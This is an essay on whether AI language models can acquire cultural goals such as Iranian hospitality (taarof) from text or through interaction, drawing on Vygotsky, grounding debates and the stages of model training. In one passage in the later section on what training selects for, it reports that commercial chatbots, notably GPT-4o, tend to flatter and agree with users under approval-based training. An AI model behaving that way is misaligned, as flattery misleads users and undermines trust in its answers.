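# Learning a culture's goals from text or through interaction with others

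## Two ways of acquiring a culture's goals

People get many of their goals from the communities they grow up in. A child raised without company might still want food and warmth, but would be unlikely to want to keep a fast, win at chess or make a visitor feel welcome. These aims and the standards for pursuing them well are *cultural goals*. Psychologists have long studied how children acquire them. Artificial intelligence researchers now ask a similar question about large language models, which pick up a good deal of human culture by learning to predict text in a very large collection. Children learn mostly among people who respond to them, while a language model learns mostly from records that people made for one another. Researchers disagree about whether this difference changes the resulting goals.

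One goal a culture can have is receiving guests properly. Iranian hosts and guests follow *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in which people often mean something other than what they say. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes a guest refusing the first two offers of food and accepting the third, which both sides understand as the real one. Suppose a neighbour visits a house in Iran and a six-year-old girl answers the door. She offers tea, the neighbour says no, and the girl believes it and goes back to her game. Her mother tells her to offer again. On the neighbour's next visit, a glance from her mother is enough to make her repeat the offer. A few years later, the girl presses tea on visitors when her mother is out, and she can also tell when a refusal is sincere.

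A language model may have read thousands of accounts of such visits in etiquette guides, memoirs and novels, and it can usually state the rule of three offers, but acting on the rule is harder. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 on 450 role-play scenes set in Iran. When the scene called for taarof, the models behaved as Iranians would expect 34 to 42% of the time. Native Persian speakers did so 81.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people of Iranian heritage who were less immersed in the culture and 42.3% for people with no Iranian background. When the scene called for directness, the models behaved as expected 76 to 93% of the time.

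This is only weak evidence against learning from text. Native speakers have taken part in more taarof than anyone else in the study, but they have also read and overheard more of it, so either route could explain their lead. The models improved when the researchers gave them the same scenes in Persian, with DeepSeek V3 rising from 36.6% to 68.6%. They apparently had much of the competence already, but the English prompts didn't bring it out. Further training on written examples, with no host or guest involved, also improved Llama 3, the only model that Gohari Sadr and colleagues tried it on. The models are also old, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still cites the result as a clear demonstration that models trained mostly on English fall back on English-speaking directness. The study does establish that it is possible to know about a custom without following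 it. It leaves open what the girl got from her mother that an account of the same visit would have left out.

### Vygotsky's account

The best-known answer comes from Lev Vygotsky, in *Mind in Society* (1978), a collection of the Soviet psychologist's papers from the 1920s and 1930s. In their introduction, Michael Cole and Sylvia Scribner credit him as the first modern psychologist to propose mechanisms by which a culture becomes part of a person's nature. His central claim is that every function in a child's cultural development appears twice, first between people and then within the child.

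Vygotsky illustrates this with pointing in the chapter *Internalization of Higher Psychological Functions*. A baby reaches for something too far away, and its hand stays outstretched. At this stage the movement is only a failed grasp. The mother sees it, takes it as a request and brings the object. Her response gives the movement a new meaning, and the baby later makes a shortened version of it as a gesture to her. Vygotsky calls this inward rebuilding of an outward activity *internalization*. He adds that it takes a long time and that many functions are never fully internalized. For example, people go on tying knots in handkerchiefs to remember things.

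On this account, help from others matters most for tasks a child can do with it but not yet alone. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (translated 2017), Vygotsky imagines two children who both solve problems at the level of a typical seven-year-old when they work alone. With leading questions and demonstrations, one reaches the level of a nine-year-old and the other only that of a child of seven and a half. Vygotsky calls the distance between what a child can do alone and what it can do with help the *zone of proximal development*, and holds that the child will do alone tomorrow what it does with help today. The exchange of offers and refusals is in this zone for the girl at the door, who can manage it with two words from her mother but not yet alone.

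The psychologist Jerome Bruner later called such help *scaffolding*. In his account, as *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) summarizes it, the caretaker gradually helps less and demands more, as the mother does in going from an instruction to a glance. The Russian word translated as "teaching" or "learning" in Vygotsky's paper, *obuchenie*, covers what the teacher and the pupil do together, so the English text makes the process look more one-sided than he meant. Educators have made the zone his most famous idea, but Gillen (2000), in *Versions of Vygotsky*, argues that he probably regarded it as neither important nor original.

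Next, the child takes over the helper's part, and Vygotsky's *Thinking and Speaking* describes experiments on this step. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had found that between 44 and 47% of what children said in their seventh year was addressed to nobody. Piaget thought that this talk did nothing useful and died out. Vygotsky arranged similar activities but added obstacles, so that a child about to draw would find the paper or the right pencil missing. The share of self-directed talk almost doubled. One boy of five and a half was drawing a streetcar when his pencil broke; he muttered "It's broken," switched to watercolours and drew a streetcar after an accident. Such talk came at first at the end of an activity, later in the middle, and finally at the start, where it served as a plan. Older children faced the same obstacles in silence, and when the experimenters asked what they had been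 thinking, their answers resembled what the younger ones said aloud. Vygotsky concluded that the talk, which psychologists now call *private speech*, turns into silent *inner speech*. On this account, the girl would first walk to the door muttering "ask her again", and later she would only think it.

Later research mostly bears him out. In *Inner Speech*, a review of the field, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) find support for his claims about how private speech develops and how it relates to a task's difficulty and to success at it. They also report, as corrections to his account, that private speech serves several purposes besides self-control, such as pretending and practising for conversations, and that it persists into adulthood.

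Most of Vygotsky's evidence concerns abilities such as attention, memory and planning. He says less about goals, and relies there on other people's studies, which found that children could follow a rule before they could consciously regulate their own behaviour. This fits the girl, who offers tea because her mother tells her to before she offers it on her own account. But the same pattern would appear if obedience and self-control matured at different ages. Similarly, the drawing experiments show children talking themselves through difficulties, but not that the words came from an adult who had once helped them, which is the part of the theory that makes other people necessary. Vygotsky wrote that only "the barest outline of this process is known."

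### From children to autotelic agents

*Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) turned the account into a proposal for building machines. The proposal starts from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. An engineer ordinarily sets the reward, and with it the goal, but an *autotelic agent* generates and pursues its own goals, out of something like curiosity. Existing agents of this kind learned in the way Piaget stressed, by exploring a physical environment, and their goals stayed narrow. Mostly they tried to reproduce states they had already encountered. An agent that explores a simulated kitchen alone, for example, might never arrive at the idea of a guest.

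Their remedy is to put such agents among people, or among other agents, who describe, instruct and explain. The agent should first learn to use the language it hears, so that repeated requests for red things, for example, teach it to sort the world by colour. It should then learn to produce the same kind of language for itself, as the child does in private speech, and in this way propose goals that nobody has set it. (Colas and colleagues call an agent autonomous once it does this, which is a weaker condition than the one defined below.)

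The proposal separates text from interaction less sharply than its use of Vygotsky suggests. Colas and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that exposure to language alone can reorganize a mind, and they treat books, films and the internet as virtual social partners. They see language models as imperfect models of a culture, from which an agent could learn about politeness or ethics. Yet they suspect that exposure to culture alone might not be enough for a truly autonomous social learner, and that the agent may need some built-in capacity for sharing intentions with others. They offer no test to separate the effect of exposure from that of taking part.

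### What differs between the two routes

In *passive absorption*, the learner learns from records made for others, and nothing it does changes what it receives. In *participatory interaction*, the learner acts, others respond to it, and its next step depends on their response. The phrase "text versus interaction" lumps together at least six differences between the two, each of which can change without the others.

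One difference is whether anyone is addressing the learner. The mother speaks to the girl, but a novelist describing a dinner in Shiraz is not speaking to a language model. Very young children already attend to what a speaker intends. An essay in Nautilus recounts an experiment in which toddlers between 16 and 19 months old played with a toy while an adult looked into a bucket and said "It's a modi!" The toddlers typically took the word to name the hidden thing in the bucket. When a voice from a loudspeaker said a new word while they looked at an object, they were reluctant to connect the two. But writing can address a learner as well. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, is written mainly for Claude and gives reasons for its rules, much as a parent might.

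Such a document cannot react to the learner. A *contingent response* is a reply whose timing and content depend on what the learner has just done. The mother says "offer again" because the girl has just walked off, whereas the constitution's text stays the same however the model interprets it. Contingency is also distinct from the learner's own action, since a learner can observe a contingent response without acting. If the girl's little brother watches from the stairs, he sees a well-timed correction that fits his sister's mistake, but he has not offered anyone tea himself.

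He does share the situation, though, since he can see the tray, the neighbour's face and where his mother glances. Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?*, argue that children depend on such clues to work out what people mean. A child who hears "bear gone" as a stuffed bear disappears can guess what the words are about before knowing any grammar. In a telephone call, people still address each other, act and respond to what the other says, but they share much less of the situation.

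Guesses of this kind often go wrong, so it matters whether mistakes have consequences. Beuls and Van Eecke describe a Flemish toddler who heard adults say *goed weekend* ("have a good weekend") on leaving the day-care centre, and who then said it at home every time they left the room to fetch a toy. In their account, expressions that fail in use gradually change their function or disappear, while those that work become entrenched. A drama class in which children play host and guest would let the girl act and get replies, but her mistakes would not send a real guest home without tea.

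The final difference is whether the relationship lasts. According to the Nautilus essay, children learn more readily from a teacher they know, and they trust a speaker less after hearing that person call an apple a dog. Scaffolding depends on a lasting relationship in a more basic way, since the mother can replace an instruction with a glance only because she remembers the last visit. Even if everything else were the same, a stranger who corrected the girl once would not know whether to help less the next time.

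A comparison between a child with a teacher and a child with a book changes nearly all of these at once, so we could not tell from a difference in the result which of them mattered.

### Where the training of a language model falls

A current language model is trained in several stages, which occupy different places on this list. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict each next piece of text in a large corpus. This is passive absorption. Training corrects the model's guess at every step, somewhat as consequences correct a learner's mistakes, but the correction depends only on how well the guess matches the text, and the text continues the same way whether the guess was right or wrong. A model that correctly predicts the words of a rude host does as well as one that correctly predicts those of a gracious host.

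*Post-training* covers what developers do after pretraining to shape how the model behaves. Some of it resembles pretraining on selected text. In *document training*, the model learns from ordinary prose about the values it should have, often written by another model. Anthropic has used documents about Claude's constitution and fiction about AIs that behave admirably. The documents may be written with the model in mind, but they aren't adjusted in response to what the model does with them.

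In *chat-format training*, a model learns from written examples in which a user asks and an assistant answers. As in a conversation, the user's second remark depends on the assistant's first. But the assistant's words came from someone else, and the model learns to predict them. If the model would have answered differently, the user's next remark stays the same. The model's position is close to that of someone who watches others talk without joining in, except that the model can't see the room.

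Some methods fall between this and learning from one's own conduct. In one of their two training experiments, Gohari Sadr and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour a better answer over a worse one. They drew their examples partly from the answers of the five models they had tested, including Llama 3, the model they trained. The judged answers therefore included some of Llama 3's own and many from other sources.

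Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own behaviour. The model writes an answer or carries out a task, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that gave up at the neighbour's first refusal would get a low score and become less likely to give up. This is closer to the girl's correction than the methods before it, but it lacks most of what surrounded the correction. A bare score comes with no reason, the guest is usually a simulation or a line in a prompt, and the model doesn't remember the attempt the next time it tries, although its tendencies have shifted. Some training settings are also richer than others. For example, Anthropic has added tools to some of its training environments, so the model can act as well as talk.

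Conversation with users has nearly everything else on the list, but it usually doesn't change the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what training has taught it. If a user in Isfahan tells the model that it took no for an answer too soon, it can apologize, offer again and do better for the rest of the exchange, but the correction usually won't carry over to the next user. There are exceptions, since some products keep notes from one conversation to the next, and a company may use conversations as material for later training.

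The table sets the stages beside the girl's lesson. Its entries describe the usual case, and developers can and do build exceptions.

| | Addressed to the learner | Contingent on the learner | Learner acts | Shared situation | Mistakes have consequences | Relationship lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl at the door | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, from mother and guest | yes |
| Pretraining | no | no | only predicts | no | for prediction only | no |
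| Document training | sometimes | no | only predicts | no | for prediction only | no |
| Chat-format training | to the role it will play | no | only predicts | no | for prediction only | no |
| Reinforcement learning | usually | yes, often as a bare score | yes | partly | yes, the weights change | no |
| Conversation in use | yes | yes | yes | partly | within the conversation | sometimes, through stored notes |

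"Text versus interaction" is therefore a matter of degree on more than one scale. The girl belongs on these scales too, since she hears stories, watches television and will one day read novels that describe dinners. The clearest difference between her and a language model may be timing, which the individual columns don't capture. When her mother corrects her, the exchange and the lasting change in her happen together. A language model learns most of what it knows about hospitality at a stage when it has no exchanges, and its fullest exchanges come at the stage when they change it least.

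### Internalized, grounded and autonomous goals

A goal learned from text or through interaction might be sound in one way and defective in another, so three properties need separate definitions.

A goal is *internalized* if it guides conduct in new situations without anyone prompting, watching or rewarding. Vygotsky uses the word for an activity that has moved inward, whether or not the child cares about its purpose. Sakhaeirad and colleagues use it for a grasp of the social logic that connects a situation with the fitting action, and they conclude that models lack it. Their seven small Persian-capable models correctly answered 76.7% of factual questions about Persian culture and 55.4% of questions that required applying a custom to a scene, though the questions about scenes may simply be harder. A model given extra pretraining on Persian text accepted more descriptions of proper behaviour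 than the original (91% against 63%) but rejected far fewer violations (30% against 73%). The extra reading seems to have made it readier to agree with anything that sounded Persian, though this is only one pair of models. These tests can't show whether a model has internalized a goal in the sense used here, because they pose questions and so don't show what it would do unasked.

A goal is *grounded* if something in the world, and not only relations among words, determines whether it has been met. The girl achieves her goal when the neighbour is at ease and has had her tea. In the taarof study, a model succeeded if another model judged that its answer matched a written description of what Iranians expect. The judge agreed with human raters 94% of the time, so the measure is a good one, but it doesn't involve a real guest.

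A goal is *autonomous* if the agent can reflect on it and keep, revise or drop it. Pursuing a goal without supervision is not enough, since a thermostat does that.

Hospitality shows that a goal can be grounded or internalized without being both. A boy who can see whether a guest is comfortable, but tries to help only when his mother is in the room, has a grounded goal that he hasn't internalized. A learner that has only read about guests might insist three times in every story and conversation without a reminder. If its idea of a contented guest consists only of the words that usually follow "guest" in novels, its goal is internalized but not grounded. Whether language models are in that position is disputed.

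A grown man may press food on every visitor without being supervised, and read their faces well, yet be unable to ask whether the custom still makes sense with a friend who is recovering from an eating disorder. His goal has the first two properties but lacks autonomy. A woman who marries into an Iranian family may instead think the custom over, find it generous, drop the parts she considers insincere and keep the rest, yet still need a nudge from her husband when a guest first says no. Her goal is autonomous but not yet internalized, and the nudge reminds her to act on it.

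## Whether text alone can ground a goal

Philosophers and computer scientists who debate grounding mostly ask about words, such as whether a language model that has read about guests but never met one can mean guests by "guest". Goals raise the further question of how to tell whether they have been met, since someone can know what a guest is and still have no way of telling whether a particular guest feels welcome.

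A goal is grounded if facts about the world determine whether the agent has achieved it, but the agent may be unable to find out. A man who asks in his will for everyone at his funeral to eat well has a grounded goal, because its success depends on how much food there is, but he won't be alive to learn whether there was enough. A goal is *correctable* if the agent can notice when it is failing and change what it does. The girl who offers tea has a goal that is both grounded and correctable, since she can see in the neighbour's face whether the offer has worked.

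It is also unclear which goal a language model is pursuing. A model that writes a warm welcome may be aiming to put the guest at ease, or only to produce text that readers would recognize as warm. A welcome that achieves one goal usually achieves the other, but a flawless display of taarof (Persian ritual courtesy) achieves only the second when it makes the guest miserable.

### An octopus on the line

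The best-known argument that text is not enough comes from Bender and Koller (2020). *Climbing towards NLU* defines the form of language as anything observable about it, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. It defines meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can use *e* to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A system that learns only to predict text receives expressions but no intents, and Bender and Koller hold that it cannot learn the intents from any amount of text.

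Bender and Koller illustrate the limits of learning from text alone with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus who knows no English taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies to A. One day he cuts the cable and answers in B's place. He handles small talk easily. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, he replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to say at such moments. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, he has nothing useful to tell her. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

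Bender and Koller's octopus argument has not held up as a prediction about models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models of the time often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas a model has read many accounts of people in trouble and what they did next. Bender and Koller had insisted that the amount of text makes no difference. Still, the models' success doesn't refute the argument outright, because it covers only systems that learn by predicting text, and many of those models had also gone through post-training.

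Bender and Koller's octopus story also bears on goals, though they do not use it that way. The octopus wants company. He has it as long as A keeps writing, and he can tell when A stops, so his goal is grounded and correctable even if the words he sends mean nothing to him. If he also came to want A to be safe, that goal would be grounded too, since A either survives the bear or doesn't. But he would have no idea how to pursue it, and if A died, he would know only that the messages had stopped.

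Hospitality by telegraph would fall somewhere between small talk and messages that require knowledge of the physical world. Bender and Koller grant that small talk can do without grounding because its purpose is mainly social, and an exchange of offers and refusals is mostly social too. The octopus in their thought experiment could invite A to dinner three times and accept her third refusal gracefully, but he wouldn't know that she had nothing else to eat.

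After the octopus cuts the cable, he moves from passive absorption to participatory interaction. Bender and Koller still deny that he means anything, so their argument must rest mostly on the lack of a shared situation, since he cannot see the islands. The exchange might help him a little, for example if A pointed out that she had asked about rope, not nails.

A model may be able to get some grounding from computer code, as Bender and Koller partly concede. Public code collections contain unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner able to recognize these tests would have some grounding in addition to form. Reinforcement learning on programs that run gives a model much more of this grounding, because the output shows whether it has succeeded and training changes its weights accordingly. Practising hospitality on a simulated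 guest does not ground a model in the same way, because the guest is also text.

### Bodies, partners and something to lose

Unit tests would not satisfy Birhane and McGann (2024). *Large Models of What?* takes the enactive approach in cognitive science, which starts from living beings that must keep acting to stay alive and treats thinking and speaking as part of that activity. On this view, language is something people do, and a corpus is to language what a sample of water is to a river. An utterance eases some tension between people engaged in something together, and it is incomplete until somebody responds to it. Taarof fits this description well, since a first offer of tea hardly counts as an offer until the guest has refused it.

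Birhane and McGann hold that human language depends on embodiment, participation and precariousness, and that models lack all three. *Embodiment* matters because people whose words fail them can fall back on what they both see and feel, while a person and a model have no such common ground against which to adjust their use of terms. They suggest that talking to a model is like playing a video game that generates new landscape wherever the player walks, but in which a rock blurs when seen from close up. *Participation* is the joint work of keeping a conversation on course. People ask one another for clarification every 84 seconds on average, and they change the language as they use it, whereas a training corpus is fixed. *Precariousness* is having something to lose. ChatGPT risks nothing when it writes a sentence, whereas a living body falls apart unless it keeps itself going, and people risk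 their standing when they speak.

Their example of all three is the vocabulary that people on social media invent to get past automatic moderation, such as "unalive" for "dead" and "accountants" for sex workers. People coin these words because the subjects matter to them, and others in the community understand them because they share the experience. Birhane and McGann think a model might swap words if prompted, but would be unlikely to do so under any pressure of its own.

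Some of their evidence comes from ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, including a conversation in which it kept losing track of the discussion, and is no guide to current models. The main argument doesn't depend on that evidence, but we need to separate its parts before applying it to goals. Embodiment and participation bear on whether a goal is correctable. What counts as a welcome varies from guest to guest, and the girl finds out what suits this neighbour by watching and asking. She has also been a guest herself, and felt at home in some houses but not in others. Beuls and Van Eecke make a related point about abstract words. They think a conversation about eternity would be hollow without some experience of things like permanence and boredom.

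Precariousness does not seem to determine whether someone has met a goal. A waiter on his last night at a restaurant that is about to close has little to lose if one table has a bad evening, but whether those diners enjoyed themselves is still a fact about them, and he can see whether they did. An enactivist could answer that he cares only because he is a living creature who has depended on others all his life. That may be true, but it would explain why the goal matters to him, or what makes it his own, not what determines whether he has met it.

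Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, update the enactive argument in a way that also applies to reinforcement learning. They allow that chatbots adapt to the person they are talking to and sometimes resist, for example when a user maintains that the earth is flat. But they define making sense of things together as something that takes two autonomous agents, and an autonomous agent must keep itself in existence and have norms of its own. A model's norm is its loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, and this comes entirely from outside the model. A reward would be another outside norm. A robot would share more of the user's situation, but it would still have nothing to lose unless someone built it to be mortal, as researchers have done with an artificial agent.

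Whether a goal is grounded, though, depends on what its norm is about, not where the norm came from. The girl learned her standard of hospitality from her mother, but what matters is whether that standard is about guests.

### Borrowed words

Another philosophical tradition, externalism, requires much less for reference. Externalists hold that what a speaker's words refer to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, including how other people have used those words. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to models. Suppose Lucy has picked up the name "Peano" from people who use it for the mathematician. She has had no contact with him, and her only belief about him is false. When she says "Peano" she still refers to him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. By the same reasoning, a model needn't know anything about the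 nature of guests to refer to them. The text it learned from has a history that leads back to real guests, and Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this may be enough.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts the externalist premise but holds that speakers' intentions probably play some part in fixing reference. Lucy at least intends to use the name as the people around her do, but it is unclear whether a model intends anything.

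If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, then a model that has the goal of making guests feel welcome has a goal about guests, and text alone has grounded it. But inheriting reference from text doesn't show that the model has the goal, since a press release can refer to customers' comfort without anybody pursuing it. It also doesn't give the model a way to correct mistakes. For example, Lucy might decide to write Peano a thank-you letter. She cannot succeed because he died in 1932, but she could not learn this from anything she inherited with the name.

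Whether text alone can ground a goal depends on the goal. The rules of chess define checkmate, and a written list of the moves is enough to show whether it has happened, so text supplies both the standard and the evidence. A religious fast may also have written rules, but whether someone has kept it depends on what they ate. No rule defines feeling welcome, and a text can at best record that someone felt it.

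This argument does not depend on any of the six differences between text and interaction. It requires only that the people who wrote the text, or the people they learned their words from, had dealt with the things they wrote about. This is as true of pretraining as of later training, so reinforcement learning is not needed.

### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière think grounding requires more than a history of use. They begin with a puzzle from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more symbols. A language model's *vectors*, the lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text, seem to be in the same position. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of "grounding" and argue that only one of them, the connection between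 a representation and what it represents, solves the puzzle. Linking the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog doesn't solve it, because the image also needs a connection to dogs.

The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for such a connection. An internal state must carry information about the thing, and a selection process must have favoured the state because it carries that information. The second condition gives the state a function, much as hearts have the function of pumping blood because that is why hearts still exist.

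Text meets the first condition because people who live in the world wrote it. In a blog post on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that humans, too, know about quarks and ancient cities only through long chains of testimony and instruments. They argue that models meet the second condition mainly through post-training. When developers train a model to be accurate, the states that help it give true answers persist, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that predicting text may be enough in domains with strict rules. Research indicates that models trained on board game moves can encode the position on the board, and that this encoding affects their output.

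This argument carries over to goals more easily than the others because it is already about success. But it is hard to say what training has selected for. Suppose a developer trains a model to be a good host by having Iranian raters read its conversations with simulated guests and pick the more gracious reply. The states that persist will carry information about which written replies the raters approve of. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises a similar objection from within the same theory of representation. It concludes that pretrained models represent which words occur together, and that further training redirects them toward human beliefs, as texts and annotators express them.

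If the raters are good judges of guests, a model trained on their choices will behave much like one trained on whether guests came back. But if the raters admired a third round of insistence that left real guests feeling trapped, the first model would go on insisting, while the second would learn to stop. Training on approval in general may already have had a similar effect. Cuffari and colleagues note that commercial chatbots tend to flatter their users and agree with them, and that this became particularly evident with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One would expect this if training rewards replies that people like. A child could go wrong in the same way, since the girl could learn just to please her mother. But the neighbour is there as well, so the girl has a chance of noticing if her mother is wrong about what the neighbour wants.

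This argument depends almost entirely on whether mistakes have consequences, and then largely on who or what decides that something was a mistake. Mistakes can have consequences for a model trained by reinforcement. Acting in the world helps only if training takes the results into account. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that attaching a language model to a robot adds nothing if the model only translates commands for another system that does the moving, whereas newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from perception, action and success together. A robot that learned to pour tea in this way would have a grounded goal of filling the cup, but not of pleasing the guest.

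A reader of the blog post objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle. This is a fair point about understanding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand. The objection has less force against grounded goals, because a thermostat can fail to keep a room at 20 degrees even though it understands nothing.

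### Talk without practice

The sociologist Harry Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, supports both sides. He has studied the physicists who detect gravitational waves for 45 years, and he holds that a person can come to understand a practice through immersion in its members' talk, without carrying it out, which he calls *interactional expertise*. He tests for it with imitation games, in which people from one group try to pass as members of another under questioning. Anyone can pretend to have brown hair by lying, but passing as a physicist in front of physicists, which Collins has done twice, takes a great deal of unspoken understanding.

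If Collins is right, someone who could never lift a teapot might acquire the standards of Iranian hosts by spending enough time in conversation with them. He mentions people with severe physical disabilities who become fluent in this way. Such a person would know a good reception from a bad one, so the goal of receiving a guest well could be grounded for them even if others had to carry it out.

This is often taken as encouraging for systems that learn only from text, and Collins himself says that his research programme has to count as supportive of recent AI. But he regards spoken conversation as the crucial part, and he had nearly everything that distinguishes interaction from reading. Physicists spoke to him, responded to what he said and knew him for decades, although he did not do physics himself. His success in imitation games is therefore evidence that conversation can replace practice,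 but it leaves open whether reading alone would be enough.

Collins grants that language models come nearer to human socialization than any earlier kind of AI, since they pick up patterns that people have put into text and nobody has to write out the rules. But he objects that a model's education starts in the wrong place, most of the way through the school stage. Children acquire their native language and first moral concepts at home, in what he calls *primary socialization*, and learn to read at school.

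Collins says he is speculating about what a language model has missed. A parent calls a rattle a rattle every time, and from this constancy the child learns that there is a stable world and that some descriptions of it are true. This sense of truth, he suggests, is the first component of a moral sense. Families can teach this because they are small and, like research groups, keep out most other views. On the internet, a model meets every view at once, and people on the margins of society are often the most active. Collins argues that the problem isn't a lack of consciousness, because a newborn who could miraculously read and got the internet instead of a family would not form a stable world either.

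Collins's evidence about models is dated. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his, but one apparently did not exist and two had altered titles of books by other people. A referee could not reproduce this with a later version. Collins replied that a better answer, without an explanation of the mechanism behind it, doesn't show that the problem is solved.

His argument suggests that a model learning a goal such as hospitality has too many standards, whereas the octopus had too little contact with the world. The girl learns what counts as receiving guests well because her mother, aunts and grandmother do it in much the same way. A model has read about gracious hosts, mean hosts and parodies of both. The world could settle whether each one's aims are met, but pretraining favours none of those aims.

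Collins describes post-training as *retrospective* socialization, with developers as surrogate parents. In OpenAI's case, workers at an outsourcing firm in Kenya helped by labelling toxic text. He doubts that this can work, because adults who correct a young person can build on an early grasp of truth and consistency, which in his view models lack. Reinforcement learning therefore comes too late. He would rather have a machine grow up in an ordinary family, once it can understand speech and recognize objects.

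Collins's argument may not need the family. The imaginary newborn goes wrong because it reads everything, but a developer could pretrain a model on a small, consistent library. Collins gives little reason to think this would fail, except that the model would lack the trust and face-to-face contact that families also provide. He may have found a seventh difference between the girl and the model, which is how narrowly someone has chosen what the learner encounters. The contrast between text and interaction tends to hide this difference.

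*Large language models and scientific discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) discusses a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained how they had decided to ignore a paper from the fringes of their field. They relied largely on unwritten, tacit knowledge built up in conversation within a closed group of experts, and models have no access to that knowledge. Much of a standard of hospitality also passes from one generation to the next in conversation. In the car after a dinner, a family might say, "The rice was dry," or "Why did nobody ask about her mother's operation?" A boy listening in the back seat would learn the standard without taking part, so the learner needs access to the talk, and a recording might be enough. Reinforcement learning would give a model some of this knowledge indirectly, if the raters had grown up hearing such talk.

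Collins and Thorne also argue that models improve because the available text has improved. In 2023 ChatGPT failed Colin Fraser's "Dumb Monty Hall problem", a variant of the game-show puzzle about whether to switch doors. Models solved it about a year later, which Collins and Thorne attribute to what people had written in the meantime or to corrections people had added by hand. They then devised a new variant, which a panel of models answered very differently from a panel of people, and predicted that the models would soon answer it as people do. Their explanation fits both failure and success, so this evidence cannot show whether the models improved because of better text or better reasoning.

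Their other finding, *overshadowing*, is more useful for thinking about goals. It occurs when one answer is so common in the written record that a model still gives it after a small change to the question has made it nonsensical. A host makes much the same mistake when he follows custom and presses a third helping on a guest who has just mentioned his stomach surgery, but he can usually tell from the guest's expression that something is wrong.

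### Grandad and the ducks

Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, thinks that reference arrives late and that only other people can teach it, whereas the arguments so far treat it as something a learner needs early on. Wallis's example is Amara, a small child who makes a noise like "duck". She may only be associating the sound with Grandad, who said it the last time they were at the pond. Grandad assumes that she wants to see the ducks and takes her there. Even if she was saying "yuk" about her nappy, she has now learned that this noise leads to ducks. If she didn't want to go, she can let him know. She learns only later that the word refers to the birds. Thinking with symbols also comes later, and adults teach it to children in the zone of proximal development. Vygotsky's account of pointing works the same way, except that the child stretches out a hand instead of making a noise.

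Unlike Lucy, who has a word that refers but no way to be corrected, Amara makes a noise that doesn't yet refer to anything but either gets her to the pond or fails to. Wallis might hesitate to say Amara has a goal, because on this account a mind at her stage replays sequences that ended well and doesn't picture a future state.

Wallis places language models at the same early stage. They complete *practices*, and those they have learned from text are ones people carry out in words. When a model recommends glue on pizza, it is performing the practice of convincing people. Making a good pizza is a different practice that takes place in kitchens. In the same way, a model trained on text would have learned to sound like a host.

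There is little evidence that language models act by continuing remembered sequences of behaviour. Wallis built a simulated robot vacuum cleaner that runs a maze this way, which shows that the method can work but not that language models use it. Wallis also suggests that a model playing chess is completing the performance of a game, without needing to reason about the pieces. The board game research that Coelho Mollo and Millière cite counts against this, at least as a general claim, since a model that learned only from moves can learn to track the board. But a guest's state of mind is much less tightly connected to the words on the page than a chess position is to the list of moves.

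If Wallis is right about Amara, a learner most needs a partner who takes her to mean something and acts on it. Similarly, in the octopus story, A reads the octopus's "Cool idea, great job!" as a comment on her catapult, and Bender and Koller say that she supplies all of its meaning. Grandad also supplies all the meaning in Wallis's example. Bender and Koller consider this an illusion on the listener's part, whereas Wallis, like Vygotsky, thinks it is how a child begins to mean anything.

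Whether this generous interpretation works depends on whether the one being interpreted learns from what happens next. When Amara makes a noise and Grandad takes her to the pond, she learns more about what that noise will get her. People interpret models just as generously in millions of conversations, but the models' weights usually don't change. Reinforcement learning on those conversations could change them. Just as Amara's lesson depends on where Grandad takes her, the score for teaching hospitality would have to depend on how the guest's visit went, and a rater who sees only the transcript may not know that.

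## When a goal taken from a culture becomes one's own

Suppose a man urges every guest to take a third helping of rice because he still imagines what his grandmother would say if he didn't. She died ten years ago, and nobody else would mind if he stopped. His goal is both grounded and internalized, but in some sense it is still hers. Psychologists and philosophers have several accounts of what would make it his own, and they disagree about whether it matters how he acquired it.

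### What it takes to own a goal

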